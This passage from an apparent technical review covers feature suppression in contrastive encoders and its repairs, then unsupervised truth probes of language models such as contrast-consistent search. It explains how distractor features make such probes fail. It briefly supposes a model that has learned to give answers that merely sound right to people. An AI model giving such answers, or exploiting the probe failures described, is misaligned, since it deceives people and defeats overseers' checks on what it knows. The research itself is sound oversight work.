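The modification multiplies the sum over the negatives by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, which takes two lines of code and gives the ordinary loss when $\varepsilon = 0$. For the brown dog and its three negatives, a margin of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.555 to 0.745 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, where the encoder had almost nothing left to learn, it raises the loss sevenfold, from 0.018 to 0.129.

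This change is less selective than the method's name suggests, because every negative's exponential grows by the same factor. At a temperature of 0.5, the chestnut horse keeps its 61% of the weight on the negatives. The altered loss still depends only on similarities, regardless of which features produce them. With very many negatives, the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible, and the altered loss equals the ordinary loss plus the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$. The same encoders then minimize both losses, including encoders that suppress a feature. Any benefit has to come from finite batches and the course of training, where the margin keeps the gradient from fading once matching has become easy.

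On Trifeature, the method with a margin of 0.1 improved the readouts of colour, shape and texture at each of three temperatures, averaged over three runs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the readout accuracy of MoCo-v2, a version of momentum contrast, from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best of three margins, and to 80.9% and 80.7% at the other two. Across eight comparisons on other image datasets, training on the altered loss alone averaged 76.0%, about the same as the 75.9% from ordinary training. Training on both losses together did better than training on either alone.

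Robinson and colleagues also trained encoders on lung scans from a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A linear readout explained 61.5% of the variation in how much air patients could force out in one second, up from 56.6%, and 69.1% of the variation in the total they could exhale, up from 66.1%. Accuracy on a breathlessness score rose only from 50.4% to 50.6% at the best margin. They note that not all the improvements are statistically significant, and none of the four margins they tried raised the average on every outcome.

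A later comparison in *Learning the Unlearned* is less encouraging. Implicit feature modification again helped on Trifeature, raising shape accuracy from 81% to 99%, but on photographs of celebrities it lowered accuracy on hair colour, smiling and gender by one to five points. It also did worse on CIFAR-MNIST, which adds an unrelated handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 picture as a fourth channel. Ordinary SimCLR identified 29% of the objects, while SimCLR with implicit feature modification identified 11%, about the rate expected from guessing.

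Users of this method have to choose $\varepsilon$, but they don't have to specify which feature is at risk. But the method seems to help most when the encoder already represents the weaker feature to some extent.

### A criterion from discriminant analysis

Wu and colleagues replace InfoNCE altogether. Their Fisher contrastive learning treats each image in a batch as a class with two members, its two views, and applies a criterion that statisticians have long used to find directions that separate classes. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the scatter of the views around the average embedding of their image, and $\Sigma_B$ the scatter of those averages around the overall average. The loss is

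$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\big)$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. If both matrices are diagonal, with entries $w_j$ and $b_j$, the trace is the sum of $b_j/(w_j + \lambda)$ over the embedding's dimensions. A dimension therefore scores well if it varies a lot between images and little between views.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A shortcut that matches perfectly across views, with $b = 1$ and $w = 0$, scores 10. A harder feature that augmentation disturbs, with $b = 1$ and $w = 0.4$, scores 2. An encoder that represents both features scores 12, so learning the harder feature still lowers the loss after the encoder has learned the shortcut, whereas InfoNCE may have saturated by then. But an encoder that uses its second output to copy the shortcut scores even higher, at 20.

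The recovery theorem of Wu and colleagues rules out such copies by assuming that the encoder's outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which the loss does not enforce. For an encoder with $d$ outputs, the theorem concerns the $d$ uncorrelated features that vary most between images relative to their variation between views of one image. It also assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to compute these features and that they are clearly more stable across views than the next most stable feature. If training reaches the best possible score, a linear readout can recover all $d$ features exactly, and a score close to the best guarantees a small error.

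In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, the encoder keeps the features with the most variance. Here it keeps the most stable ones, which protects a faint feature but not one that augmentation disturbs more than it disturbs the shortcuts. Random bits are perfectly stable, so they would again be encoded first, leaving only the remaining outputs for the picture. According to a supplement to the paper, the raw score can also reward pure noise. An output with variance $v$ and no relation to the image scores $v/(v+2\lambda)$, because the average of two noisy views still differs from image to image by chance.

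Under Wu and colleagues' strict definition, an encoder suppresses any feature that a linear readout cannot reproduce exactly. To check for suppression in this sense, researchers must list the target features before examining the encoder, although training does not require the list.

The experiments are small. In a simulation, two classes formed C-shaped curves in the first two of 18 coordinates, and the other 16 contained noise independent of class. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier classified 85.3% of points correctly with the new method's embeddings and 58.0% with SimCLR's.

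The medical application concerns acute promyelocytic leukaemia, which can cause fatal bleeding within days but responds well to early treatment. Wu and colleagues pretrained encoders on a public collection of about 10,000 images of white blood cells. They then retrained the whole network on labelled cells from 82 patients and tested it on 24 others, 12 with this form of leukaemia and 12 with another. The network averaged its predictions over each patient's cells. It classified 18 of the 24 patients correctly after Fisher pretraining, 17 after VICReg and 16 after SimCLR. The areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well the scores rank the patients, were 0.826, 0.799 and 0.715 respectively.

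A difference of one or two patients could easily be chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. No one identified a feature of the cells that SimCLR had suppressed, so the result could have other explanations, such as the different optimisers used for the two methods. Wu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Rebuilding the input alongside matching

Autoencoders resist random bits because they have to reproduce the whole picture, but their representations of photographs are weak. Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of training. Their predictive contrastive learning hides some patches of an image $x$, and a decoder $D$ tries to restore the whole image from the encoder's output:

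$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + 10\,\lVert D(f(M(x))) - x\rVert^2$$

where $M(x)$ is the image with the patches hidden and $f$ is here the encoder without its projector. If the encoder ignores the digit in front of a background, the decoder gets the digit's pixels wrong and the second term stays high. The decoder is unnecessary after training, so the finished encoder costs no more to run.

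On Colourful Moving-MNIST, this is the method that brought the digit readout from about 15% to 88.3%, with training that began with the restoration task alone. On ImageNet it made little difference with the full set of augmentations and a large one without them:

| Training | All augmentations | No colour distortion | Cropping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring patches only | 43.7% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
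| SimCLR | 67.9% | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| MoCo | 71.1% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Both tasks | 71.0% | 65.9% | 64.1% |

MoCo is the fairest comparison, since Li and colleagues used its training scheme for the contrastive half. Restoring patches recovered about half of what MoCo lost without colour distortion. The method also raised the standard accuracy score for locating people's joints in photographs from 61.4 to 65.1. Li and colleagues think contrastive training had concentrated on clothes and general appearance.

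Robinson and colleagues object that adding an autoencoder harms some features to save others. It does, but the gains were much larger than the losses. The digit readout was 72.5 points higher than with the best of four contrastive methods, and the background readout was 2.5 points lower. On photographs of faces, gender rose by 8.6 points and age group by 5.7, while ethnicity, which had suppressed them, fell by 1.1. Most people would accept these losses unless they cared only about the background or ethnicity.

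The advantage almost disappears when the encoder is fine-tuned with labels. On Colourful Moving-MNIST, SimCLR then identified 92.4% of the digits and the combined method 93.3%. Preserving a suppressed feature therefore matters most to people who use the encoder as it is, or who have too few labels to fine-tune it.

Restoration requires no guess about which feature is at risk, but the pixel error weights features by how many pixels they affect and how strongly. A decoder can therefore miss a small lesion with almost no increase in error, while mistakes in the texture of a lawn increase it much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may preserve information no later task needs.

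### Planted numbers in images and captions

The hardest test of these repairs uses models that match images with captions. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* gives every image in a dataset its own number, writes the number across the top in handwritten digits, and adds the same digits to the end of the image's captions. A caption about a baseball player at bat, for example, ended with "1 0 1 9 9 2". The researchers added the numbers after augmentation so that cropping could not remove them.

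They used two standard datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, in which each image has five captions. They fine-tuned CLIP, which had already been trained on a very large number of image-caption pairs, and trained VSE++, a much smaller model, from scratch. They tested both models on retrieval, both finding an image's captions and finding a caption's image. For each direction, they recorded how often a right answer ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten, then added up the six percentages for a maximum score of 600.

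In one control, only the images or only the captions had numbers, so the numbers were useless for matching. CLIP's score did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly, if at all, so the digits did not cover up anything important. In the other control, the researchers drew the numbers at random from a limited range, and the damage grew with the size of the range, as it had with random bits.

When each training image and its caption shared a unique number, both models retrieved perfectly on test pairs that also had numbers. Without numbers in the test pairs, VSE++ did no better than random ranking because it had learned only to match the numbers. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, having lost some of the features it started with.

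The researchers then tried two repairs, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. Latent target decoding adds a reconstruction task for captions. A decoder takes the caption's embedding and predicts the embedding that Sentence-BERT gives the same caption, rather than reconstructing the caption word by word. Sentence-BERT is a language model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The reconstruction error can be an extra term in the loss, or training can minimise InfoNCE subject to a limit on that error. If the caption's embedding has to retain the caption's meaning, the image encoder must also represent that meaning to match the embedding.

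The scores below are for test pairs without numbers:

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

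Latent target decoding recovered about a quarter of the score CLIP had lost on each dataset. For VSE++, it recovered two thirds on Flickr30k but only a fifth on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification recovered about half of what CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but none of what VSE++ had lost. The unrepaired models in the implicit feature modification runs scored nearly the same as those in the table, except that CLIP reached 159.4 on MS-COCO. The 27-point gain from latent target decoding for CLIP on Flickr30k is the least certain, because the unrepaired runs differed by about 12 points.

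The formula for the altered loss suggests that the margin failed with VSE++ because unique numbers can separate every pair by a wide margin, so a model can meet a stricter requirement by relying on the numbers even more. CLIP began with useful features, and the margin may have slowed their removal. Li and colleagues' method worked better when the encoder was trained to restore patches before contrastive training began, which also suggests that the starting point matters.

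Latent target decoding works without any knowledge of the shortcut, but it depends on a model that already represents what captions mean, so someone has in effect specified what to preserve. This is reasonable for captions, but no equally good target exists for data such as an unfamiliar kind of medical scan.

The same paper argues that captions cause suppression even without planted numbers. If one caption mentions "a red car" and another puts the car "on a street", an image embedding that includes both details cannot match either caption perfectly. The paper presents a theorem that contrastive training never yields an image representation containing everything in all the captions. But the proof assumes that training discards whatever the current caption lacks, and InfoNCE has no explicit term that penalises extra information. Without planted numbers in training, latent target decoding raised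 VSE++'s score by 11 points on Flickr30k and 7 on MS-COCO but left CLIP's unchanged. Natural captions may therefore cause some suppression in small models, though far less than the numbers do.

### Learning in stages

If training holds a feature constant across all the candidates, the encoder has to use other features, but it loses the one held constant. *Learning the Unlearned* proposes multistage contrastive learning, which lets the new encoder lose that feature but keeps the earlier encoder to retain it.

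The first stage is ordinary contrastive training. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into $K$ groups by their embeddings. In the second stage, a new encoder trains with negatives only from the anchor's own group. If the first encoder had grouped Trifeature images by colour, the second would have to tell red images apart, and colour would not help. Each later stage uses only negatives that have shared a group with the anchor in every earlier stage. Finally, the method joins the embeddings from all the encoders into one vector.

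The number of stages is limited because the groups shrink quickly. With $N$ rounds of clustering, $M$ images and batches of $b$, the method requires

$$K^N \le \frac{M}{b}$$

so that an average group can still fill a batch. With 50,000 images and batches of 256, the limit is 195 groups, which permits three rounds with five clusters or seven with two.

The paper compares three stages of five clusters with SimCLR and with feature dropout, in which an adversary alters the input images to spoil the features in use:

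| Readout | SimCLR | Feature dropout | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81% | 75% | 100% |
| Trifeature, colour | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Celebrities, smiling | 75% | 89% | 79% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, object | 29% | 78% | 87% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98% | 86% | 99% |

Feature dropout recovered most of the objects but damaged features that SimCLR had represented well. Training in stages recovered more of the objects without that damage. It also took three times as much training as SimCLR and produced a representation with three times as many dimensions. These differences could explain some of the smaller gains, but hardly a rise from 29% to 87%.

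It is hard to predict how many stages a dataset needs. With two clusters per stage, the digits in CIFAR-MNIST kept suppressing the objects through stage 4, so the method would have appeared not to work if training had stopped there. At stage 5, the encoder abruptly switched to the objects and lost some of the digit information.

The researchers also applied the method to CLIP, with three further stages of training on 12 million image-caption pairs. They tested it on pairs of images that have very similar CLIP embeddings but differ in some obvious way, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger of two models and from 19.3% to 24.4% for the smaller. The larger model's accuracy on colour and appearance doubled to 80%, but its accuracy on orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, even though the original CLIP embedding remained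 in the joined vector. With a plain similarity score, the added embeddings can outweigh the original one even when the original gives the correct answer. The baseline was CLIP as released, so ordinary training on the same extra data might have produced part of the gain.

Because it uses clusters, the method does not need knowledge about the feature at risk. This should work when the dominant feature has a few values, such as ten colours or ten digits. It should fail with the planted numbers because every image has a different one, so the encoder could still tell images in the same cluster apart by their numbers alone.

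### Choosing what the training examples have in common

Someone who knows which feature is at risk can choose training data that holds the competing features constant. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* did this for the sound model that had lost emotion while learning keywords. It restored emotion with a collection of acted speech about 120 times smaller than the corpus that had suppressed it. The recovery took only 150 training steps, so the model already had the capacity to represent emotion. Training for 400 steps instead raised the emotion score by about three more points and lowered the keyword score by about one more.

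The paper also rules out two other explanations. Using all 2,048 numbers in the model's embeddings, instead of the first 1,024 used in the standard test, closed only 18% of the gap, so the unused half does not account for most of the missing information. General damage to the model also does not explain why the larger collection of clips, whose captions named emotions, failed to help, since no score fell by more than 0.9 points across nine tasks.

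What set the acted speech apart was how often its captions repeated. The paper drew sets of 128 clips from each corpus and counted how many clips had exactly the same caption as another in the set:

| Training corpus | Clips per distinct caption | Share with a duplicate caption |
|---|---|---|
| Acted speech, fixed sentences | 19.9 | 55.6% |
| Clips with captions naming emotions | 1.2 | 3.8% |
| General sounds | 1.1 | 0.3% |
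| Spoken words | 5.5 | 0.6% |

The acted speech has the least varied captions in the table, which makes it the worst corpus by the usual standards. Filling batches with similar scenes raised the similarity between a caption and the most similar other caption from 0.83 to 0.89, but the share of duplicate captions stayed at about 4% and emotion did not recover. Replacing the captions with 16 short ones about tone of voice raised that share to 98%, and emotion partly recovered.

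These figures take little compute and can be calculated before any training, and the paper recommends publishing them with every new corpus. They are a rough guide, because a duplicate caption does not by itself show which remaining property of the sound can distinguish the clips. Four corpora are too few to establish a rule, and most of the fine-tuning results, apart from those for caption replacement, come from single runs.

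This fix depends more than any other on knowing which feature is at risk. Someone had to decide that tone of voice mattered, and then find recordings in which actors spoke the same sentences in different tones. The paper predicts, but does not test, that mixing these recordings into a large natural corpus would weaken the effect, because most of their negatives would then be clips that the model could again tell apart by the scene.

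## Distractor features in unsupervised truth probes of language models

All the repairs so far apply to an encoder during training. A similar capture can happen after training, when researchers search a finished model for a feature without using labels. The most studied feature is truth. A truth probe is a small classifier meant to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Most probes learn from labelled statements. An unsupervised probe would be valuable where people cannot supply reliable labels, for example because the questions are too hard for them or because the model has learned to give answers that sound right to them.

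### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes-or-no question, they made a contrast pair by adding each answer to the question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token.

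The two halves of a pair differ in their endings, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the difference in endings, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average of all the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half, and did the same for the "No" halves. They then trained a linear probe,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the normalised activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only $\theta$ and $b$, and leaves the language model alone. The output should be the probability that the statement is true. For a pair with halves $x^+$ and $x^-$, the loss is

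$$\ell = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 for the "Yes" half and 0.2 for the "No" half, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85, which counts as a "Yes".

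The loss does not determine whether a high output means true or false. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice, although they also describe a way to choose without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The wrong answers may not have been the cause, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way.

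Burns and colleagues based the method on the idea that truth is consistent under negation and that few other features in a language model are likely to be.

### Four questions and a meaningless word

A small example shows the problem with that idea. Each of four questions forms a pair with a "Yes" half and a "No" half. Two pairs have the word "Banana" added to both halves, and the other two have "Shed" added to both. The last two columns give the outputs of two probes for each half.

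| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is grass green? | Yes | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two outputs add up to one, and one of them is zero. Both probes therefore have a loss of exactly zero, but the word probe answers only two of the four questions correctly.

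The word probe detects a combination, "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", which is present in exactly one half of each pair. This combination is a distractor feature, a property other than truth that satisfies the probe's unsupervised objective. A probe that detected "Banana" alone would not satisfy the objective, because the word is the same in both halves of a pair. It would give 1 and 1 for the first two questions and 0 and 0 for the others, for an average loss of 1.5, compared with 0.25 for always giving 0.5.

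Normalisation removes whatever all the "Yes" halves have in common. It leaves the distractor in place because the combination of added word and ending is present in only half of them. Truth remains for the same reason. A comment on Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) points out that truth is itself a combination in this set-up, since a completed statement is true if its ending matches the right answer. The distractor has the same structure, with the added word in place of the right answer.

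*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any function $h$ assigning 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with zero loss whose answers are exactly $h$. The probe sets $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. For example, four questions have 16 possible labellings, and each has a probe with zero loss.

Farquhar and colleagues' other theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any such probe and any desired labelling, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives the desired answers. It is built by replacing both outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the original probe disagrees with the labelling. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, whose sum is just as close to one. The confidence term also stays the same if it includes Farquhar and colleagues' correction, which treats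 outputs near 1 like outputs near 0.

The theorems allow probes of any form, while CCS uses linear ones, but this restriction may exclude few labellings of the training data. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that the training set can easily have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. A linear probe can then usually fit any labelling that contains both answers. Most of these labellings would not generalize to new questions, but one based on a property that the model represents would.

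### Inserted words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which feature CCS finds in practice. They used three language models and three datasets, and trained 50 probes in each setting from different random starting points. They also tried two simpler methods that ignore consistency. One finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves vary most (the top principal component), and the other sorts the differences into two clusters.

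In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, each question was whether a film review was positive or negative. Without the added words, all three methods classified the reviews well using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With the words added at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, about 50%. The two simpler methods identified the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes, which differed only in their starting points, did not.

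The researchers also tried a more natural distractor than random words like "Banana". They told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS did so more uniformly than with the random words. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in the smaller T5. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

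This experiment does not show that the probe detects a belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could be detecting only whether Alice's word and the final answer are the same, which would be a combination like the one in the table.

In a third experiment, the task was to name the topic of a short text. The experiment never stated Alice's opinion of that text, but worked examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. They did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic, and neither T5 model showed Chinchilla's clear split among probes.

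A distractor is not always more prominent than the right answer. When the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, the topic remained more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's activations. The simpler methods found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the word instead.

### Why the most prominent feature wins

If truth and a distractor can both reach zero loss, which one the probe finds depends partly on how strongly each feature varies in the activations. Suppose that truth moves the two halves of a pair to +1 and −1 along one direction, and a distractor moves them to +3 and −3 along another. A probe with a weight vector of length one gives 0.73 and 0.27 if it is aligned with truth, and 0.95 and 0.05 if it is aligned with the distractor. Both probes are perfectly consistent, but the confidence term of the loss is 0.072 for truth and 0.002 for the distractor. The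 truth probe would need weights three times as large to match the distractor probe's confidence term.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, connect this to the top principal component. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

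$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The squares are large when the halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. The direction of greatest variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose top principal component reached 70.1%, about a point below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning prominent in the activations and easy to find. Truth was often salient on their datasets, but the same method finds a distractor when the distractor is more salient.

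Schouten and Bloem measured how much each term of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS works well, its accuracy averages 95.6%. The average is 93.8% with only the confidence term and 65.4% with only the consistency term. Preventing the probe from always outputting 0.5 by other means did not restore the lost accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that output. It also draws the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with hardly any variation, all outputs are close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one and satisfies the consistency term regardless of what the direction encodes.

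Schouten and Bloem also found an unplanted distractor in COPA, a dataset of questions about cause and effect. One question asks what happened after a man cut into a long line, with "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" as the options. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on the dataset. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem, which gives a list of directions ranked by how strongly the two halves of each contrast pair oppose each other. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the next predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

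The eigenvalues also provide a label-free warning that CCS may be unreliable. When one is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, and CCS tends to give stable results. The eigenvalues are more even on COPA and other datasets where CCS is unreliable. But a single large eigenvalue does not show that the feature is truth, since a strong enough distractor would presumably produce one too.

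### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel anything that flips between the halves, including truth, but keep an added word, which both halves share. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each cluster separately.

In the four-question example, the pairs with "Banana" would form one group. Within that group, the word probe's feature is always 1 in the "Yes" half and 0 in the "No" half, so subtracting each half's average removes it. The truth feature remains because the right answer is "Yes" for one of the two questions and "No" for the other.

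They repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy on the reviews themselves:

| Method | Random words | Random words, normalised by cluster | Stated opinion | Stated opinion, normalised by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
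| Probe trained on labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

CCS recovered more than half the gap to the labelled probe in both experiments, even though the researchers did not normalise the test data by cluster. The top principal component improved only in the experiment with random words. It had less to recover in the one with a stated opinion, which distracted probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's unstated opinions on any of three models.

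Clustering did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS classified 66% correctly with a plain prompt and 76% with one that presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%. This test had no distractor for clustering to remove. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the prompt changes the kind of knowledge the model simulates, and their method cannot separate that from the model's own knowledge.

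The method also assumes that the averages contain no information about the right answer. If they did, the algorithm might group the pairs by right answer, and normalising each group would remove the truth feature along with the distractor.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replace the probe with a search over labels, which they call internal coherence maximisation. It looks for labels $y_i$ for a set of examples $x_i$ that maximise

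$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $P$ comes from the language model. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high if the model can predict each label after seeing the others. $I$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

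Without the contradiction count $I$, giving every example the same label can score well, because the labels are then easy to predict. When the researchers removed $I$, the search almost always ended that way on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions.

The method was far more accurate than CCS, scoring 77.0% against 67.0% on GSM8K (school maths problems), 90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA, and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, it came within about a point of the accuracy achieved by training on correct labels. Part of the gain over CCS may come from fine-tuning the whole language model on the labels the method finds, which CCS does not do.

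Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. They paired poems so that exactly one of each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the language model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. Labels that followed this simple rule would probably be easy to predict from one another, but the model does not connect the sun with the quality of poems, so nothing led the search to that rule instead of another. They conclude that their method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model.

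Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features are logically consistent. It does narrow the choice, since most arbitrary labellings are hard to predict, but it offers less protection against a salient distractor. If every label agreed with Alice, a language model could easily predict each one from the others, and no two labels would contradict each other. Wen and colleagues did not test their method with planted distractors.

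### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some were unsupervised, and others learned from labels on much easier questions. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they ran a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly labels examples using the model's own previous labels. Earlier work had found the two methods' labels similarly accurate.

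In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers gave one of the two, picked at random, an irrelevant feature:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

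All three features were equally unrelated to correctness. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient to the model. They did not measure salience separately, so the damage is their main evidence for this ranking. Clustering before normalisation did not noticeably reduce the professor's effect on CCS or the top principal component. The professor named a different number for each problem, so the activations may not have grouped neatly by which solution the professor favoured.

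They also tested features that were already in the data, using statements by politicians and other public figures labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed better with the leaning labels than with the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statements were correct, this was still true of all methods except combinations of many principal components. The results were similar for online comments, where most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual content even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

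Normalisation can also remove truth. If the right answer to every training question is "Yes", the "Yes" half of every pair is true, and subtracting the average of those halves removes truth along with the ending. As expected, CCS and the top principal component did much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong, which this explanation does not predict.

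The researchers tried combining many probes and adding labelled easy questions, but each remedy helped only in some cases. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods precisely when they have no labels to check the results.

### Probes and contrastive encoders compared

Two of these sources make limited comparisons with other kinds of unsupervised learning. EleutherAI, a research group, likens paraphrasing a statement to augmenting an image, since both change the surface form but should preserve the label. Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems to an earlier finding that training without labels apparently cannot recover the separate factors behind a dataset. Neither source discusses feature suppression in contrastive encoders, so the rest of this comparison is an inference from the two sets of results.

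The two objectives have similar parts:

| | SimCLR | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Two views of one image | One question with each answer |
| Consistency | The embeddings should match | The probabilities should add up to one |
| Against trivial answers | Different images should spread out | One probability should be near zero |
| What training changes | The whole encoder | One small probe on a frozen model |
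| Output | Often 128 numbers | One number |

In both cases the objective alone does not determine which feature is learned, just as InfoNCE can have several minima that represent different features. Salience helps determine which one is. Variance plays a similar role in CCS and in the linear model of Xue and colleagues, where the strongest features fill the embedding's limited dimensions. A CCS probe learns only one direction, so if it learns a distractor, it has no room for truth.

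Distractor features affect truth probes differently from contrastive encoders because the language model is frozen. When SimCLR trains on images with 20 random bits, even a classifier trained on labels can no longer identify the objects from the embeddings. With random words in the prompt, CCS classified 53% of the reviews correctly, but a probe trained on labels classified 94% correctly, so the activations still contained the information that CCS missed. Recovering it requires only another probe, as with the second direction on COPA, whereas a contrastive encoder may need retraining. But someone still has to recognise which direction represents truth. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that checking a short list of candidates would be enough, because a language model probably represents the beliefs of many people and groups in order to predict what they write.

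A shortcut in contrastive learning, such as a colour histogram, stays the same across the two views, whereas a distractor in a truth probe must flip between the halves of a pair. An added word is the same in both halves, so it can mislead a probe only if the model also represents the word's combination with the answer. Random bits in an image need no such step. This difference makes clustering possible, because averaging the two halves cancels truth and keeps the word, which can then be found and removed separately. Averaging two views of a photograph would keep both the colour and the object, because the views share both.

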